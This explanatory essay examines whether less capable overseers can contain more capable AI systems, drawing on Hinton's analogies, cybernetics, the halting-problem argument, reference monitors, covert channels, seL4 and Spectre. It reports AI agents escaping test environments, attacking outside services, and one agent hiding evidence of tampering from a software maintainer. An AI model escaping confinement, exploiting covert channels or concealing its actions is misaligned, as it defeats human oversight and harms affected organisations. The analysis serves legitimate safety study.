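# Can less capable systems reliably contain more capable ones?

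## What it means for a weaker system to contain a stronger one

In writing on artificial intelligence (AI), containment means keeping a system's effects within limits that somebody else sets, whatever the system is trying to achieve. It becomes difficult when the system (the stronger party) is more capable than the people or programs that set the limits (the weaker party). The difference in their capabilities is the capability gap. Weaker parties also constrain stronger ones outside AI: slow-breeding animals hold off fast-breeding microbes, less powerful computers check the answers of more powerful ones, and groups of people restrain their strongest members. For AI, the question that matters is whether such arrangements last as the capability gap grows.

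### The baby and its mother

Much of the public argument goes back to Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that Hinton told the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas on 12 August 2025 that a baby controlling its mother is "the only model we have" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. He was arguing against the idea that people can stay "dominant" over "submissive" machines. According to *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* (Egan), he expected much smarter systems to find ways around that and to control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy. He proposed instead giving AI "maternal instincts", so that it would still care about people after it had surpassed them, but he did not know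 how to do this technically.

Hinton has worded the claim in several ways. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in December 2024, he called a baby's control of its mother "the only good example I know of", but added that the two do not differ much in intelligence and that evolution had to put a lot of work into the arrangement. By November 2026, as quoted by Field (2026) in *'Sock puppets'*, he was saying only that there are "not many examples in nature". In a podcast exchange reproduced in the commentary *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, he asked for cases of a *much* smarter thing under the control of a much less smart one, and the host answered "Zero". By Hinton's 2024 account, the word "much" excludes the baby too. If mother and baby are close in intelligence, their case is evidence only about a small gap, not a growing one.

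Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, had already offered a counterexample while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. In posts collected by Harrison Dupré in *Meta's Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*, he wrote that political, business and military leaders often have staff who are smarter than they are, and that most people have no trouble leading such a group. This is enough to show that the word "only" is wrong. It is weaker evidence against the version with "much" in it, since a minister and her advisers are all human, and her control over them rests on laws, salaries and the obedience of other people. LeCun expected machines to stay in the adviser's place because they would have "hardwired drives to submit", but this assumes the point in dispute.

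Hinton and LeCun are closer than their exchange suggests. When Hinton made his proposal in 2025, LeCun called it a simplified version of his own "objective-driven AI", in which the architecture allows only actions that serve objectives people have set, subject to guardrails. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* reports that he thought two guardrails essential, submission to humans and empathy. Egan quotes two people who rejected Hinton's framing. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li called it "the wrong way to frame it" and wanted AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, briefly interim head of OpenAI, preferred collaborative relationships between people and machines to instilling human values in the machines.

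### Four kinds of hold

Hinton's use of "control" covers at least four arrangements, which fail for different reasons. Suppose a shop owner cannot follow her own books and hires an expert accountant.

Suppose a shop owner employs an accountant who knows more about bookkeeping than she does. If her bank refuses any transfer above a set sum without her signature, that is containment. It works whether or not the accountant is honest, but it fails if he finds a channel (a route by which he can affect the outside world) that the bank's rule does not cover. If she goes through the books every month and has him correct what looks wrong, that is supervision. It depends on her being able to recognise a bad entry, which gets harder the more expert he is. The threat of prison is deterrence. It leaves him able to steal, and it works only while he expects to get caught and has something to lose. He may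 also be her brother and want the shop to do well. She then has influence over someone who cares about her, and she needs neither the bank's rule nor any grasp of bookkeeping, but she does need his affection to last and his idea of her good to match her own.

The mother and baby illustrate only the last of these. A baby cannot limit where its mother goes or what she does, judge her work, or threaten her. Its crying moves her because of what she is like. At Ai4, Hinton himself attributed a mother's care to instincts and social pressure. The social pressure comes from other adults, who are about as capable as she is, so that part of the influence is not the baby's. The baby's control is also narrow. Crying will generally get it milk but not a kitchen knife, because influence over a carer secures one's welfare only as the carer sees it. Li's complaint about agency has real force here, whether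 or not the rest of it is right.

Hinton's other analogy is about supervision rather than containment. Field reports that in November 2026 he compared a person supervising a far more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult, and added that the real difference could be much greater. A five-year-old who cannot tell whether the adult is doing the accounts properly might still be able to keep the adult behind a locked door. Hinton has also supported containment explicitly. According to *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026), he joined 400 scientists in October 2026 in calling for a global AI containment body.

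Containing a stronger system through influence requires first making it care about people, and Hinton does not think present systems do. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes the remark that "their main concern is not our well-being" but whatever goal people give them. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* argues that adding care through training would not be enough. On Hinton's own reasoning, a capable system will work out that it must go on existing to reach its goals, and the commentary concludes that self-preservation will override a trained preference for people's welfare when the two conflict. That conclusion does not follow. If survival matters to the system only as a means, it serves whatever the system ultimately wants, and a system that ultimately wanted people to be well would have a reason to risk itself for them. Hinton replied similarly at Ai4 that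 most caring systems would not want to remove the instinct to care, because they would not want people to die. The weaker part of the argument is the assumption that training produces that final goal, rather than something that resembles it while the system is still being tested.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) comes close to formalizing the difference between influence and containment. It reverses the roles in Hinton's proposal, so that the machine is the child and a "mother" network has to bring it up to care for third parties. In a small simulated world, a few people get thirsty, and the child can either bring them water or continue a task of its own that earns it reward. While the mother is present, it supervises the child by checking each action the child proposes and replacing any harmful one with a correct one. Meanwhile, the child learns to score every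 action from 0 to 1 for how acceptable it is to the people affected. After the mother leaves, a veto allows only actions that score at least ½, or the highest-scoring ones if none does.

A veto is safer than weighing the score against the reward, because a large enough reward can outweigh a low score. If the child multiplied the two, a harmful action with a score of 0.2 and a reward of 100 would come to 20, and would beat a harmless action with a score of 1 and a reward of 10. Balogh proves that any gate of this kind fails once the reward is large enough. A fixed penalty also fails, unless the rewards have a ceiling and the penalty is big enough to match it. The veto in effect sets the value of a forbidden action at minus infinity, so no reward can outweigh it. In the experiments, the child did no avoidable harm across 486 episodes.

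But the result holds only while the veto and the rule for updating the network stay protected, and Balogh has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep them. The experiments also did not measure any capability advantage of the child over the mother. They usefully show that a constraint can hold as the incentive to violate it grows, but leave open whether it would hold as the child becomes more capable relative to the mother.

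### Stronger at what?

Hinton said that a mother and her baby do not differ much in intelligence, which is odd because they differ greatly in their ability to talk and plan. He presumably had in mind a scale long enough to include a superintelligent machine, on which all humans sit close together.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that no single scale can settle which of two systems is stronger. They take general intelligence to be the ability to use information to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments. Any way of weighting those goals and environments into one number is arbitrary, because for every formula that gives a system a certain score, another formula that is about as plausible gives it a very different one. For example, a chess program beats its owner at chess but could not find its way to city hall,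 so which of the two is stronger depends on the task.

Capability is how well a system achieves results in a given kind of task, so a claim that one party is stronger must specify the task. For containment, the relevant tasks are those that determine whether the system gets out. A prisoner who is better at mathematics than every guard is no more likely to escape if escaping takes a key. But a system that is mediocre at nearly everything could defeat a barrier if the one thing it does well is finding flaws in barriers.

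This helps the weaker party less than it seems to if the stronger one pulls ahead on nearly every measure at once, which is how most writers define superintelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect even the most capable systems to fail occasionally at seemingly obvious tasks, but the weaker party cannot choose when those failures happen. Structural conditions, which are features of the situation that help the weaker party regardless of its capabilities, give it a more dependable advantage. For example, the bank's requirement for the shop owner's signature would constrain a cleverer accountant just as well, provided that he could neither forge it nor talk her into giving it.

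### Repeated tests

One success is little evidence that a constraint is reliable. Its reliability is the chance that it holds every time it is tested, which falls quickly as the number of tests grows. If a constraint holds with probability *p* on each test, and the outcome of one test does not affect the others, it survives *n* tests with probability *pⁿ*. The chance of surviving 100 tests is about 37% if the constraint holds 99% of the time, and about 99% if it holds 99.99% of the time.

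| Chance of holding on each test | 10 tests | 100 tests | 1,000 tests | 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% | practically 0 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If a system faces ten times as many tests, its failure rate must be ten times lower to keep the expected number of failures the same. Hinton made a similar point in a panel discussion in August 2026, reported in *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026). He noted that people say the defender may have more resources, but said the attacker has to succeed only once, while the defender has to succeed every time.

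It is also hard to tell which row of the table applies. A constraint that fails 3% of the time will pass 100 independent tests in a row about one time in twenty, so 100 clean tests cannot rule out that rate with much confidence. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 clean tests.

All of this assumes that attempts are independent, which is false if the opponent learns from failed attempts. In a corridor of 100 doors with exactly one unlocked, an intruder who tries doors at random and forgets each result has a 1% chance of getting in on every attempt. The building then has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts. An intruder who remembers which doors were locked also starts at 1%, but if every earlier attempt has failed, the chance rises to 2% on the fifty-first attempt, 10% on the ninety-first and 100% on the hundredth. Memory alone reduces the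 building's chance of surviving 100 attempts from 37% to zero. An intruder who can also reason about how builders place doors will need far fewer attempts.

Dependence between attempts can also help the defender, if each failed attempt leads someone to check the safeguards. Which side gains depends on who learns more from the failure. A stronger party that understands its situation may also make no attempt until it expects to succeed. In that case, a long record without breaches covers only occasions when the constraint wasn't tested.

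### Questions to put to any case

Four questions get most of the way to judging whether a weaker party's hold on a stronger one is likely to last.

1. What advantage does the weaker party have? It may be a capability in which the "weaker" party is in fact ahead, or a structural condition such as holding the key or moving first. For the baby it is a fact about the mother's motives.

2. Does the advantage shrink as the gap grows? Supervision looks exposed here, because it draws on the skill in which the supervisor is falling behind. A lock need not weaken merely because the prisoner has learned more mathematics. The baby offers no guidance, since nobody has seen the arrangement with a mother a thousand times more intelligent.

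3. How does failure show itself? A hungry baby is loud. In July 2026, Egan reports, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models of theirs had escaped their test environments and hacked into other systems, so those failures came to light. The stronger party may have reasons to prevent that. Field recounts a safety evaluation in which an AI agent hid the evidence of what it had done from the person maintaining the software it had tampered with. Failures that stay hidden also spoil the arithmetic, because nobody can count them.

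4. How many failures can the weaker party bear? Hinton's remark about the attacker who needs to succeed only once is true where a single breach is final. A shop can survive one theft and change its locks. Evolution could afford a very large number of neglected babies on the way to the mothers of today, and it is hard to see how the "lot of work" that Hinton credits it with could have gone on without them.

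## From 1956: general limits on what a regulator can control

An early general limit on control came from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby asked how well any regulator, from a thermostat or automatic pilot to a brain, could keep something within bounds despite disturbances. He used "variety" for the number of different states a thing can take, and proved that the variety of outcomes cannot fall below the variety of disturbances divided by the variety of the regulator's responses. He called this the law of requisite variety.

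### Eight disturbances and two responses

In a simple example, a dial has eight positions, and a disturbance is about to send the pointer to one of them. The regulator can see which one, and can either leave the pointer alone or turn it halfway round the dial.

| Disturbance sends the pointer to | Result if left alone | Result if turned halfway | Regulator's choice | Final position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
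| 1 | 1 | 5 | leave | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | leave | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | leave | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | leave | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | turn | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | turn | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 | turn | 3 |
| 8 | 8 | 4 | turn | 4 |

The regulator has cut eight possible positions to four, and it cannot do better. Each position appears only once in each of the two result columns, so at most two disturbances can end at the same position. Eight disturbances therefore lead to at least 8 ÷ 2 = 4 final positions. In bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities, the disturbances have a variety of 3 and the responses have 1, so the final positions have at least 3 − 1 = 2. To hold the pointer at a single position, the regulator would need eight responses.

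Ashby's proof covers any such table in which no outcome appears twice in the column for one response. He pointed out that no new device can overturn the law, since it concerns only how entries can fit into a table. A more ingenious regulator with two responses would still leave four positions. The other side's ingenuity matters only if it gives that side more moves. If a stronger party doubles its number of effective moves, the weaker party has to double its responses to keep the range of outcomes from growing.

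Ashby drew some severe conclusions from this limit about what weaker parties can control. He reckoned that Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more", though he left the claim to be tested later. But a dictator does not have to answer every move by every citizen. He has to prevent a few outcomes, such as his own overthrow, and can leave most of the rest alone.

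### Walls and tolerances

A simple regulator can be enough if something else reduces the disturbances first. If the dial has notches that let the pointer rest only on odd numbers, a push towards 1 or 2 ends at 1, a push towards 3 or 4 ends at 3, and so on. The same two responses can then limit the outcomes of all eight disturbances to two positions. In Ashby's extended formula, if each outcome appears *k* times in every column, the minimum variety of outcomes, in bits, is the variety of the disturbances minus log₂ *k* minus the variety of the responses. Here *k* is 2, so the minimum is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 bit, or two positions.

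Ashby illustrated this with a tortoise and a fencer. A tortoise's shell makes all sorts of blows and bites almost harmless, and the tortoise doesn't need to know which is coming. A fencer without armour must instead match the opponent's variety with skill, by watching closely and meeting each attack with the right parry. If the opponent learns a hundred new strokes, the fencer's job becomes much harder, but the tortoise is unaffected unless one of those strokes can break its shell.

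A regulator also needs fewer responses if more outcomes are acceptable. On the dial, two responses are enough for complete success if any position from 1 to 4 will do. Ashby called lowering one's standards a "somewhat trivial solution", but containment often aims only to keep outcomes within a broad acceptable range. A jailer only needs to keep a prisoner inside, however the prisoner spends the day, and a locked door can do that without a separate response to each thing the prisoner might try.

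Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* describes a bacterium that finds food and avoids poisons with only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement. It presents this as contradicting Ashby's slogan that only variety can destroy variety. The slogan does need qualifying, but Ashby's formula with *k* already allows the surroundings to reduce some of the variety.

Ashby thought that a small regulator that cannot grow could control a very large system only by finding constraints, which are regularities that make the real variety of the disturbances smaller than it looks. Three dangers that can each be present or absent make eight combinations, but if two of them always occur together, there are only four. Relying on constraints works well against weather or disease, but it is riskier against an opponent, who may drop a habit on learning that somebody relies on it.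 A constraint that the opponent cannot drop, such as the lack of a key, is much more useful.

### Does the regulator need a model?

A regulator with enough responses still has to pick the right one. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, argued that this requires modelling the system. If they were right in the everyday sense of "model", containing a much more capable system would look hopeless, because the weaker system would have to reproduce within itself the workings of something it could not understand.

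Conant and Ashby proved something more modest. They measured success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is the average uncertainty about what will happen. It is zero if the outcome is always the same, and for equally likely outcomes it equals their variety in bits. An optimal regulator makes it as low as possible. Suppose such a regulator sometimes responds to the same state of the system in two different ways, and these lead to different outcomes. Shifting a little probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one would lower the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. All the responses it uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without changing that outcome. The simplest optimal regulator is thus a rule that assigns one response to each state of the system, which Conant and Ashby called a model.

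In the dial example, the rule is to leave the pointer for 1 to 4 and turn it for 5 to 8. This rule "models" the dial only in that it depends on which half the pointer is heading for. A rule that gives the same response in every state would also count as a model if no other rule did better. "Good" is an odd word for low entropy, since a thermostat that keeps a bedroom at exactly 45°C has perfectly predictable results and so would count as good. The word "every" in the title is wrong, because Conant and Ashby themselves noted that some optimal regulators are not models, though these are more complicated than necessary.

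Later readers have criticized the theorem harshly. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher quoted in *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, called its claim "simply false" if making a model has its usual meaning of working out a system's structure from information about it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) describes the theorem's premises as very unlikely to hold in real settings and finds no immediate use for it in studying neural networks.

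*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version that does cover every good regulator, with a different definition of a model. In the paper, a regulator counts as good if there is a set of acceptable situations that the regulator and its surroundings never leave once they are in it. For each internal state of the regulator, an observer can list the states of the surroundings that this set allows, and treat the list as what the regulator "believes". The paper shows that these lists change as a careful reasoner's beliefs would, so that after each action and each new sensor reading, the new list still includes every state the surroundings could be in.

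Even a doorstop passes this test. It has only one internal state, so its single "belief", that the door is somewhere in the acceptable range, never changes. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and contrast it with that of a detective, whose beliefs have to follow the evidence closely. They therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always start by building a model. Some weaker parties can likewise hold something back without understanding it. But the proof assumes that the surroundings behave as specified, and a doorstop fails if someone violates that assumption by taking the door off its hinges.

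### What feedback costs in information

A regulator needs information, and Ashby saw that it can regulate no better than the channel supplying that information allows. One of his exercises concerns a general who faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers report to the general, each sending 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at two bits a letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, less than 6% of the enemy's ten million, so no general, however brilliant, could achieve complete regulation.

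Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, turned this into an exact bound on what feedback can add. A controller that acts blindly can lower the entropy of a system by some maximum amount, Δ*H*(open). A controller that observes the system first can lower it by at most

Δ*H*(closed) ≤ Δ*H*(open) + *I*(*X*;*C*),

where *I*(*X*;*C*) is the information that the controller *C* has about the system's state *X*. Each bit observed therefore buys at most one extra bit of control.

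Their simplest case is a switch equally likely to be at 0 or 1, with a controller that can leave it or flip it. Flipping it without looking leaves its position just as uncertain. A controller that looks first gains one bit of information and can make sure the switch ends at 0. But if the controller could force the switch to 0 from either position, it would not need to look. The same is true of the dial. Learning which half the pointer is heading for takes one bit and reduces the uncertainty from three bits to two, but a peg that jammed the pointer at 1 would remove all three bits without any observation.

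Systems that generate their own uncertainty are harder to control. Touchette and Lloyd considered chaotic systems, in which small differences keep growing. If these differences double at every step and no available action damps them, the controller must gather at least one bit per step to keep its uncertainty from growing. A controller that observes too slowly will lose track of the system, even if it makes the best possible choices given its observations.

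A controller cannot escape such limits by learning. Touchette and Lloyd's longer *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* left controllers with memory and learning for later work. *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020) describes bounds on how well disturbances can be suppressed, which hold for every stabilizing controller without access to future information, including those based on deep learning. Research continues on how much information is needed for feedback control, for example in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (2026).

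In these theorems, the system does not try to mislead its controller. A more capable system might, and the bound suggests that it could gain by reducing the relevant information its controller receives. A camera in a prison cell sends millions of bits a second, but if the prisoner has arranged what the camera records, few of them may help show whether there is a tunnel under the bed, and only those few help the guards stop an escape through it.

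### The halting-problem argument

None of these limits makes containment impossible. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that containing a superintelligent machine is impossible in principle. The core of their argument, which they had set out in a 2016 version of the paper, rests on a theorem that Alan Turing proved in 1936.

The halting problem is to find one procedure that correctly determines, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish or run forever. Turing showed that no such procedure exists. If one did, somebody could use it to write a program that reads the text of another program, checks whether that program would finish when given its own text, and then does the opposite, running forever if the answer is yes and stopping if it is no. Given its own text, this new program would finish if and only if it did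 not finish, which is impossible.

Alfonseca and colleagues reduced this problem to that of recognising harm:

1. Suppose that a procedure called Harm takes any program and any input, and always correctly answers whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*, where *T* only computes and cannot affect the outside world. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* and then, if *T* finishes, carries out an action that certainly harms people.
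3. HaltHarm harms people if *T* finishes, and otherwise never gets as far as the harmful action.
4. Asking Harm about HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether *T* finishes. Since this works for every *T* and *I*, Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So Harm cannot exist.

They defined a machine as containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. They also assumed that a superintelligence could run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. Judging whether the machine would cause harm would then require judging whether every possible program would. No single algorithm can do that, so none could contain the machine in their sense.

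The proof does not depend on the machine being intelligent. An old home computer can also run any program, if one ignores its memory limits, and no procedure can predict everything it might do. The theorem therefore does not show that containment gets harder as the capability gap grows.

### How much the replies recover

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, traces the core of the argument to Henry Gordon Rice, who showed in 1953 that no general procedure can decide any non-trivial property of what programs do. But this result concerns all possible programs, and engineers need to know about particular ones. They have verified that an operating system works as specified, just as mathematicians have proved Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement.

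Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this, so they assumed that a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs. CSER answers that designers could build one that does not. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program in principle, but people have reasons for choosing what to compute. This answer seems right, and it defeats the claim of impossibility. It does not prove that any particular AI system is safe, and CSER grants that a system's consequences may still be very hard to predict in practice.

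A monitor can also refuse every program it cannot prove safe. It then doesn't need to solve the halting problem, because it refuses any program it cannot decide about. If its proofs are sound and its account of harm is correct, it never lets a harmful program through, however capable the program's author is. Alfonseca and colleagues' definition excludes such a monitor only because its second half requires that harmless programs be free to run, which is a requirement of usefulness rather than safety.

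For example, take a HaltHarm program in which *T* searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. The program is harmless because no counterexample exists, so the search never ends. But nobody could prove this until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s, so a cautious monitor in 1980 would have refused to run it. Any monitor that always answers and never passes a harmful program must refuse infinitely many harmless ones. If it refused only finitely many, adding those programs as exceptions would produce a monitor that judges every program correctly, which is impossible because the halting problem is undecidable.

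Real machines also have limited time and memory. A tester can easily decide whether a program carries out a specified action within its first million steps by running it for that long where it can do no damage. A machine with *n* bits of memory and no outside input must either stop or repeat itself within 2ⁿ steps, so its halting problem is solvable in principle. In practice, this can take far too many steps, because even 300 bits have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

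Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the same growth with busy beavers, which are tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. The five-state champion stops after 47,176,870 steps, while the best six-state one known when they wrote took more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴. They accept that the problem is solvable for any fixed number of states, but the algorithm must become more complex without limit as that number rises. Time limits therefore make prediction possible in principle, but a monitor that has to predict everything can still need a prohibitive amount of computation.

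Often it does not have to. The harmful action in HaltHarm is a labelled instruction, so a computer could prevent the harm by refusing to execute it, without finding out whether *T* stops. This is difficult in practice because harmful actions do not come with the labels that the theorem assumes. A message or a design for a molecule may do harm only through what people later do with it, and running the program in isolation will not reveal that harm.

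The 2021 paper contains a concession that the 2016 version lacks. Alfonseca and colleagues note that approximate methods exist for many unsolvable problems, so the error rate could at best be "arbitrarily small, yet positive". This is a much weaker claim than the title makes, and it is hard to square with co-author Iyad Rahwan's remark, in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, that the result makes the containment algorithm "unusable". The errors also don't have to be escapes, since a cautious monitor makes all of its mistakes by refusing safe programs. But a low error rate over typical programs is little comfort if an opponent can pick the program, because it will look for one that the monitor gets wrong.

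Alfonseca and colleagues make their strongest argument about the drawbacks of refusing. Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires, covers only restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. They argue that tackling epidemics, poverty and climate change takes machines with powerful sensors and no such restrictions. Sealing a machine off completely would be safe but would forgo the benefits people built it for. Narrowing its channels, for instance by letting it answer only yes or no, gives up less. The weaker party can also ask the stronger one to supply the proofs, since checking a proof is usually much easier than finding it, but someone still has to state correctly what "safe" means.

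The benefit lost to containment is likely to grow with the capability gap. Suppose a hospital lets an AI system prescribe only treatments that the hospital's own pharmacists can show to be safe. While the system is about as good as the pharmacists, the rule blocks few useful treatments. As the system improves, the pharmacists will be unable to assess more and more of its best ideas, and the rule will block all of those. Patients are as well protected as before, but they get little more from a brilliant system than from a competent one, and the hospital has a growing reason to relax the rule.

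## From 1972: confining programs inside computers

A computer can often block a harmful action without predicting it, and the replies to the halting-problem argument relied on this. Computer security has worked this way since the early 1970s, when the US Air Force needed to protect secrets on shared computers. Its older machines kept secrets apart by serving one user at a time. The newer ones served many users at once, only some of them cleared to see secret files, and users could write their own programs. Writing for an expert panel, Anderson (1972) reported in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* that virtually none of these machines could withstand a "malicious user", somebody with legitimate access who deliberately tried to get more.

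The weak point was the operating system, the program that runs the machine and shares it among users. It contained 100,000 or more instructions, many of which ran with unrestricted access to memory, so a single mistake could expose everything to an attacker. Nobody could check that much code. Fixing bugs one by one had not worked either, since attackers had broken into systems that relied on having every known bug fixed.

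### The reference monitor

Anderson's remedy was to take the job of saying no away from the operating system and give it to a much smaller mechanism, the reference monitor. Whenever a program asks to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor compares the request with a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements:

1. The monitor must check every request, including those made by the operating system itself.
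2. Nobody may be able to tamper with it.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test, so that they can show it is correct.

A small checker can limit what a far more complex program does because it only has to judge requests. If a program can ask to read or write any of three files, it can make six kinds of request, and a tester can try them all. A program that makes 100 requests has 6¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, far too many to test, but the tester can ignore the sequences if each request gets the same answer whatever came before it. If the checker always refuses requests to write to the payroll file, no sequence of requests will change that file, however capable the program is. The same reasoning covers more complicated rules. If a system starts in an acceptable state, and every permitted step from an acceptable state leads to another acceptable state, the system will always be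 in an acceptable state.

The monitor therefore resembles Ashby's tortoise more than his fencer, because it works without any information about the program's purpose. But somebody has to write the list, and Anderson treated deciding who may use what as a separate part of the system. A list of forbidden requests also misses harm that comes from combining permitted ones. A program allowed to read the payroll and send email can email the payroll to a rival company without making any request that looks wrong by itself.

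### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) examined this kind of leak. Suppose a customer runs somebody else's tax program on her own accounts. The program needs to read her income, so forbidding it to do so wouldn't help. The confinement problem is to stop the program from passing what it reads to the program's owner. She will usually see no sign of a leak, whereas a mistake in her tax would appear in the answer she gets.

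Total isolation would solve the problem. A program that remembers nothing between runs and can call on no other program has no way to leak. Lampson called this rule "quite impractical", because even innocent-looking requests to the operating system can carry information, and ordinary programs depend on such requests. If the program can make them, Lampson found that it has three classes of channel:

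- Storage channels are places where the program can write and an outsider can read, such as a shared file.
- Legitimate channels are outputs that the program is meant to produce. Its bill is one, since the last few digits of the amount could contain a message.
- Covert channels are effects that nobody intended to carry information, such as how busy the program keeps the machine. Another program running at the same time may notice that its own work has slowed down.

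Security specialists now usually count storage channels as covert too. Lampson thought that an operating system could block storage channels by fairly ordinary means once somebody had found them. For the other two classes, he proposed letting the customer determine what goes into the channel. She could work out the bill herself from a published price list. She could also specify how busy the machine should look, and the operating system would slow the program down or generate pointless disk activity to match. This is simple in principle but can waste a lot of computing, so for customers who could accept some leakage, Lampson suggested limiting how much information the channel can carry instead.

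Limiting a channel is much easier than closing it. Lampson pointed out that a suitable code can get a message through reliably however faint the effect is, provided that it is not zero. Suppose the program signals each binary digit by keeping the machine busy or idle, and noise is so heavy that the receiver reads the digit correctly only 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Information theory puts the capacity of this channel at

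*C* = 1 + 0.55 log₂ 0.55 + 0.45 log₂ 0.45 ≈ 0.007 bits per signal,

or one reliable bit for about 140 signals. If the defender adds noise until the receiver is right only 50.5% of the time, one bit takes about 14,000 signals. The channel is a hundred times slower, but at 1,000 signals a second it still carries a 256-bit encryption key in about an hour. It would be hopeless for copying a large database.

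No program, however capable, can exceed a channel's capacity, so a limit on that capacity does not weaken as the capability gap grows. However, Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify all the channels in a system of even moderate complexity, and a more capable program may find one that the defenders missed.

Fixing bugs will not remove covert channels, because, as *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* explains, they are typically a side effect of trusted software working properly. Two programs on one processor slow each other down because they share it. The operating system could hide this by giving each program a false clock that advances only with its own work, but a person using the program could still time it with a watch. Giving each program a separate computer would close the channel, but it would also give up the savings that led people to share computers.

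### A kernel with a proof

Anderson's third requirement went largely unmet for decades. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues at NICTA, an Australian research centre, completed a machine-checked proof for seL4, a general-purpose kernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system. It runs with full privileges and controls what every other program can reach. They kept seL4 to about 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembly code, and left jobs such as managing files to programs without special privileges.

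They proved that the C code does only what a mathematical specification of the kernel allows, whatever requests other programs make. This rules out crashes and several common kinds of programming error that attackers exploit. A proof-checking program verified every step. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, or about 23 lines for each line of C. It took about 20 person-years, including the work on general tools, while designing and writing the kernel took about two.

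Since the proof covers every possible sequence of requests, it covers those that a far more capable program would make. In 2009, though, Klein and colleagues assumed that the assembly code, the start-up code, the hardware and the compiler (which translates C into instructions for the processor) all worked correctly. By 2013, the group had also proved that programs on seL4 cannot change or learn data in ways the access rules forbid, and had checked the compiled instructions against the C code, so they no longer had to trust the compiler. But the result on learning data excluded timing channels, which include Lampson's example of a program that varies how busy the machine is. It also required somebody to set the access rules correctly, and the group still assumed that the hardware worked.

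### When the hardware breaks the assumption

That assumption failed publicly on 3 January 2018, when researchers disclosed two families of processor flaws, Meltdown and Spectre. Modern processors save time by predicting what a program will do next and starting on it early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work can still affect how fast it fetches data afterwards, and a program can measure this. Software designers had generally reasoned as if the discarded work had never happened. Meltdown let ordinary programs on most Intel processors of the time read memory reserved for the operating system. Spectre affected processors from Intel and AMD and many based on Arm designs, and could expose one program's data to another.

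An operating system could therefore apply its access rules without a mistake and still leak secrets. Proofs of kernel correctness like seL4's remained valid, but they assume that the hardware behaves as described, and it did not. The secrets leaked through an effect on the machine's speed that nobody intended to carry information, a kind of leak Lampson had warned about 45 years earlier.

Proofs are still very useful here, because they reduce what people have to trust to a fairly short list of assumptions. But the stronger party's skill matters again for each of those assumptions. Human researchers took many years to notice that processors' discarded guesses could leak data, and a more capable program might notice the next such flaw before the people containing it do.

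### AI agents that reached outside systems in 2026

In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had acted against outside systems during tests of their hacking skill. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its case on 21 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) followed on 30 July, and the *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 4 August. All three organisations had run the tests without some of the safeguards in the models' public versions. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports a count for OpenAI's case by METR, an independent evaluator.

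| Tester | Scale | Outside organisations | Isolation from the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 700 attacking agents | Hugging Face, and one account on each of four other services | agents broke it |
| Anthropic | 6 of 141,006 runs (0.004%) | 3 | left open by mistake |
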